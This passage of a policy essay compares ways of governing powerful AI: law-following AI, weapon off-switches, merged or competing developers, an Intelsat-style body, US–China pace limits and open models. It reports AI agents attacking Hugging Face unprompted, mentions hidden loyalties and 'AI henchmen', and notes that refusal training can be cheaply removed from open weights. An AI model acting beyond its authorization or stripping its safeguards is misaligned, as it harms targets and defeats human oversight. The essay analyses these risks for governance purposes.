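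AI could make correction harder in other ways. Officials often soften a bad law by quietly failing to enforce it, but machines might enforce it anyway. There may also be much less time to correct mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, which would be too fast for institutions that learn by trial and error. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, thought that with only 24 hours to decide, the American government would have chosen a much riskier course. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists ownership of resources in space and the rights of digital minds among the decisions that may come this quickly, and whoever makes these decisions first may settle them for a very long time.

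Some rules ought to be hard to reverse. If AI made it easy to design a pandemic, having five independent policies on bioweapons would be too dangerous, because the weakest one could lead to deaths everywhere. The case for diverse policies applies to mistakes whose harm stays mostly where they were made, such as a bad drug approval or a bad monetary policy. Most questions about AI fall between these two cases, and a bloc without rivals would also decide which of its rules were too important for anyone else to change.

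## Ways to keep democracies secure without unchecked power

A measure that protects a democracy from foreign dictators can also make it easier for its own leaders to seize power, or harder for other countries to govern themselves. The main proposals for avoiding this differ over who should hold the most capable AI: one bloc under strict laws, several competing companies, an international organisation, rival blocs that check on each other, or almost everyone.

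### A leading bloc bound by law

Amodei suggests two ways to make autonomous weapons answerable to courts and legislatures. A court or a legal panel could control an "off switch", or developers could train the weapons to look for and obey legitimate authority, such as a court order. He is open to using both. His proposed ban on using these weapons at home would cover the police as well as the army, whose domestic role American law already limits.

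An off switch for weapons works only if the right number of people can use it. Suppose five judges hold keys. Each independently has a 10% chance of siding with a president who attempts a coup, and a 5% chance of stopping the weapons by mistake during a real war.

| Judges needed to stop the weapons | Chance that the switch fails in a coup | Chance of a mistaken stop in a war |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.001% | 23% |
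| Any three | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| All five | 41% | Almost none |

Requiring three looks best, but the judges would no longer be independent if one president had appointed them all. An enemy might also jam the signal or steal the keys. To avoid this, the weapons could work by default abroad and need the panel's permission only inside the country. American nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s, so the armed forces are used to weapons that the people guarding them can't fire alone.

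In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that AI agents in all high-stakes jobs, especially in government, should serve their users loyally but refuse to violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. Such an agent would refuse a minister's order to delete records that a court had told him to keep. The paper warns of "AI henchmen", which would commit crimes for their users without the fear of prison that deters human accomplices. O'Keefe and his colleagues think programmers don't need to translate statutes into computer code, as earlier scholars imagined, because current models can already read ordinary legal texts and reason about them.

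Law-following AI may not restrain a ruler who controls the law. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws without parliament. AI that followed German law would then have obeyed Hitler. Defenders can reply that a leader would at least have to change the law before using such AI for something the law forbids, which would give opponents some warning. That warning is useful, but law-following AI still wouldn't stop a president from using lawful audits to harass his critics.

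A company that builds such refusals into its models without legal backing also takes a risk. The D.C. Circuit has allowed the Defense Department to blacklist Anthropic partly because it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks. Congress could remove this risk by requiring any AI sold to the government to refuse illegal orders. Somebody would still have to test the models for hidden loyalties, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

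Amodei's idea that citizens should have AI as good as the government's would build on the principle behind the right to a lawyer. A citizen with an equally good model would still lack the government's data and its power to demand documents. Officials might also secretly use a better model to prepare a case, so they would need a duty to disclose which model they used. The right to equally good AI would help most against mass harassment that takes officials little effort, because the targets could respond as quickly as the government accused them.

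All these protections depend on the leading country's own institutions, because Amodei's conditions for joining the coalition give other members no power to enforce them in Washington.

### Several Western developers or one joint project

Several competing developers can check one another, but some people would rather merge them into a single project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). A joint project could pool chips and talent, work behind military-grade security, and avoid racing against other American laboratories.

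Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson (2024) examine the idea in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* They compare its effects on three things:

- Racing. A merger would end the race among Western developers. But China might see a government project as a greater threat and speed up its own work.
- Security. The government would have fewer sites to defend and more reason to spend heavily on them. The project would also be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder. Hadshar and Davidson think the overall effect is unclear.
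- Concentration of power. A merger would remove the domestic rivals that might expose a plot.

They tentatively conclude that a merger would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. This seems right, because a government can improve security without merging the companies, but restoring competition after a merger would be hard.

Defenders of a merger can point to the safety record of competing companies. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls this a warning to the whole industry, because other companies, including Anthropic, have had similar but less severe incidents. He says that commercial incentives can make such risks worse. Having several developers also gives spies more targets, and they need to steal from only the least careful one.

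Governments could instead impose the same tests and security rules on all competing developers. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, and cites bank supervisors as a precedent. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access in September, and OpenAI said it would do the same. The White House accord encourages similar steps.

Amodei also wants companies in democracies to agree to limit the speed of progress. He admits that some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support. An agreement among competitors to hold back their products looks much like a cartel. An exemption from antitrust law might be acceptable if it covered only safety and if regulators, rather than the companies, wrote the limits.

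There may also be too few developers for competition to protect anyone. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. Two companies can collude more easily than five, but two are still much better than one, because a worried employee can move to the competitor and warn people there.

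### An international project with shared control

A joint project would be less dangerous if no single government controlled it. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar suggest Intelsat as a precedent in *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a worldwide communications satellite system. MacAskill and Hadshar prefer it to the usual comparisons, the Manhattan Project and the physics laboratory CERN, because they expect most uses of AGI to be commercial rather than military or scientific.

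Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their investment. At first the United States had 61%, Western Europe 30.5%, and Canada, Japan and Australia 8.5% together. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's share, or 73.5%. The United States could block any such decision, since the other members had only 39%. But to pass one it needed some European support, because even with Canada, Japan and Australia it had only 69.5%. A new agreement, in force from 1973, capped any member's vote at 40%.

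The United States therefore gave up majority control of an important technology while it was still ahead, which is encouraging. But it had a practical reason to share. A satellite call from New York to Paris needs a ground station in France, so no country could run a worldwide system by itself. An American AI company depends on foreign suppliers for its chips, but it doesn't need a foreign partner every time somebody uses its model.

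Votes also matter less when one member controls something essential. In the early 1970s France and West Germany needed an American rocket to launch their communications satellite, Symphonie. The United States agreed to launch it on condition that they did not use the satellite to compete commercially with Intelsat. Europe later built its own rocket, Ariane. A member that hosted all of an AI project's data centres could put similar pressure on its partners, or seize the project.

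*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping the best AI available to many parties within and across those countries. Engineers might also encrypt the project's models so that they run only if several members supply keys. These measures would protect the members much better than votes alone.

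American policy is moving away from sharing control of AI with allies. On 20 November, President Trump said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he follows through, allies will have less to bargain with when they ask for a share of control.

The race with China would also continue under an organisation of allies. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Rival satellite networks can coexist peacefully, but each side in a race to AGI might fear what the other would do if it finished first.

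An essay from the Toda Peace Institute therefore calls for the United Nations General Assembly to start work on verifying frontier AI before the next big advance. The countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks would have a central part in setting testing standards. A body with legitimacy beyond any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

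Democracies have good reason to hesitate over an international body that certifies AI, because authoritarian governments would help to write its rules and the strongest countries could ignore it. But the body would certify AI systems, not own them, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites in democracies and dictatorships but doesn't run their reactors. It could give Ghana a say over the tests without giving China control over American models.

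### Agreed limits on pace

Rival blocs could also keep their own AI and agree to develop it more slowly. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that democratic governments seek such agreements with authoritarian ones. This was his third and most ambitious step, after putting evaluators inside companies and coordinating among democracies.

He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI's growing ability to build its successors had made progress much faster since about the summer. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown what uncontrolled agents might do, and he worried that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Now, he says, an extra year or two of research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

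On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier companies. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains the two parts that directly concern speed:

- A company that had built a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop its successors, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait.
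- Regulators could block a model above a certain level of capability if safety had not improved to match. Amodei doesn't propose specific levels.

One country can't do this alone for long. Suppose a new generation of models normally takes 120 days, and the wait adds 60 to 90 days to each. If the United States waited and China did not, an eight-month American lead would be gone after three or four generations, or within about two years. In practice the United States would lose less time, since companies could keep working with their older models.

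An agreement between blocs would prevent this only if each could check on the other. Inspectors can count chips and look for large data centres, so a limit on computing power is fairly easy to verify, but it goes out of date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls about threefold each year. After two years, a developer that stayed within the limit could do what would have taken nine times as much computing power when the limit was set. Amodei prefers limits on capability, which avoid this problem. But enforcing those limits requires testing the models themselves, and it is hard to imagine Beijing or Washington giving the other's inspectors that much access.

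China also has reason to doubt the offer. Amodei wants to keep restricting its access to chips while the two countries negotiate, and he has argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. China would therefore be promising to stay behind. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology". The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviets had roughly caught up, which counts against Anthropic's view that a large American lead would make safety talks more productive.

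Beijing has a reason to cooperate because China would also suffer if AI escaped human control. Some agreements don't require equal strength. For example, two governments can warn each other about accidents even if one has much better models. Fear of sabotage might give both a further reason to accept inspections.

Critics inside the United States also object to the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) had predicted in June that people would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Amodei now says that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone.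 His proposed law would exempt smaller companies, which makes it less likely to lock in Anthropic's dominance, but a small company that caught up would have to meet the rules just as it began to compete.

Others think slowing down isn't enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a ban partly because authoritarian states might then build such AI first. This is a good argument against a ban in one country, but a much weaker argument against a ban that both sides could verify.

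Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This shows that a leading company can slow down a little, but the delay is short compared with the year or two that Amodei hopes to gain.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but they have not agreed to any limit that inspectors could verify. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump and Xi met later that month. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) then reported that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two leaders had also agreed on a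 channel for AI safety.

Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models, keep humans in control and let each side alert the other to serious incidents (reported in Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). These aims are sensible, but none of them would slow AI development.

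Bessent announced one new result after the Shenzhen talks. Trump and Xi agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state account in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control". However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. "Major" is also undefined, and one officer approving a thousand machine-chosen targets might count as human involvement.

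The next day Trump said that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", although he had rejected a slowdown in September. KJZZ reports that nobody has explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The dispute over chips could still spoil the talks. China's Commerce Ministry said that the American rule of 16 November, which restricts renting chips abroad, violated the leaders' understandings. Yet on 24 November the ministry extended its suspension of export curbs on several critical minerals, including gallium and germanium. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* interprets this as a decision to keep the trade truce for now and save retaliation for later. By 1 December the two governments were also arguing over an American warning about doing business in China, according to WPXI's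 *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami later in December.

### Wide distribution

The remaining proposal would make AI power hard for anyone to monopolise. In *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta had published some of the most popular open-weight models, argued that open models would keep power from gathering in a few companies. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, have argued for public AI, which public institutions would build and run for citizens. Antitrust enforcement would complement both by keeping commercial alternatives available.

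Open models would help outsiders most directly. If Ghana's hospitals ran a downloaded model in their own data centre, the US government couldn't switch it off or secretly change its advice. Ghana would still periodically need new chips and a better model.

Within a country, open models spread power less evenly than they seem to, because a ministry with 100,000 chips can run 100,000 times as much of the same free model as a citizen with one. Public AI could narrow this gap by giving citizens computing power as well as software. California passed a law in 2025 to start planning a public computing cluster called CalCompute. But a state can take away a cluster it controls, so it would be safer for universities or several levels of government to run such systems independently.

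The main danger is that harmful capabilities would spread too. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can undo that training. Pranav Gade, Simon Lermen and colleagues did this to one of Meta's models for less than $200 (*BadLlama*, 2023). Because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, a dangerous ability in a closed model could soon be available to anyone.

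Zuckerberg replies that large institutions with more computing power can hold small bad actors in check. This works fairly well for cyberattacks, because developers can delay an open release while software makers use the model to find and fix flaws. It works much less well for biological weapons, where, as Amodei points out, attackers have a strong advantage over defenders. Zuckerberg's reply also assumes that the large institutions are trustworthy, but wide distribution was supposed to remove the need to trust them.

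A better form of openness would publish only models that test below a set level of danger and give broad but supervised access to the rest. But somebody would have to decide which models were too dangerous, and that would restore some of the central control that supporters of openness wanted to avoid.

### How the proposals compare

The table rates how well each proposal would protect against four dangers if governments carried it out competently. These ratings are judgements. The two versions of a Western effort have separate rows because they differ so much.

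| Proposal | Authoritarian dominance | Capture at home | Domination of outsiders | Reckless race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading bloc bound by law | Strong | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Several Western developers | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| One Western project | Partial | Weak | Weak | Partial |
| International project of democracies | Strong | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Verified limits between blocs | Partial | Weak | Partial | Strong |
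| Wide distribution | Weak | Partial | Partial | Weak |

Authoritarian dominance is least likely if democracies keep a lead or combine their chips, factories and researchers, so a law-bound bloc and an international project rate highest. Several competing developers may also keep democracies ahead, but they give spies more targets. A merged Western project might extend the lead, or provoke China into a larger effort. Verified limits would stop either side from pulling far ahead, but could fail badly if one side cheated. Open models would give the Chinese government every advance, although they would also make other countries harder to dominate.

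None of the proposals gives strong protection against capture at home. Law-following AI can't stop a leader who controls the law, and rival companies can't do much about a president who commands the army. Foreign partners could refuse to supply their keys to an international project, but the host country might find a way to do without those keys. Wide distribution makes a monopoly by one company less likely but still leaves the state with far more computing power than its citizens. A single Western project makes capture easier. Verified limits between blocs help only by giving legislatures more time to act.

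Outsiders gain little from the first three arrangements in the table, because the leading country could still cut them off. An international project would protect its members but leave everyone else dependent on them. With two blocs of similar strength, a small country could play one against the other, though the blocs might agree on rules that harm it. Open models would give a small country AI that nobody could withdraw, but wouldn't guarantee it new chips.

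Only verified limits directly address a reckless race. A single Western project or an international one would end some of the competition, but probably not with China. Domestic legal limits govern how a state uses AI and may not affect how fast it builds the next model. If several developers remain, they will keep racing unless regulators stop them, and wide distribution adds more competitors.

Combining proposals would fill some of the gaps. A country could have law-following AI, several supervised developers and an agreement with China on the pace of AI development. But it couldn't easily combine that agreement with unrestricted open models, because each side would be responsible for thousands of developers it didn't control.

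Some trade-offs would remain under any combination of these measures. Whoever can stop everyone else from building dangerous AI has enough power to coerce them on other matters, and giving that power to an international body only changes who might abuse it. Spreading AI more widely makes tyranny harder but gives more people the chance to cause a disaster. Inspectors who can see enough to verify limits on AI can also learn what to copy or which data centres to bomb.
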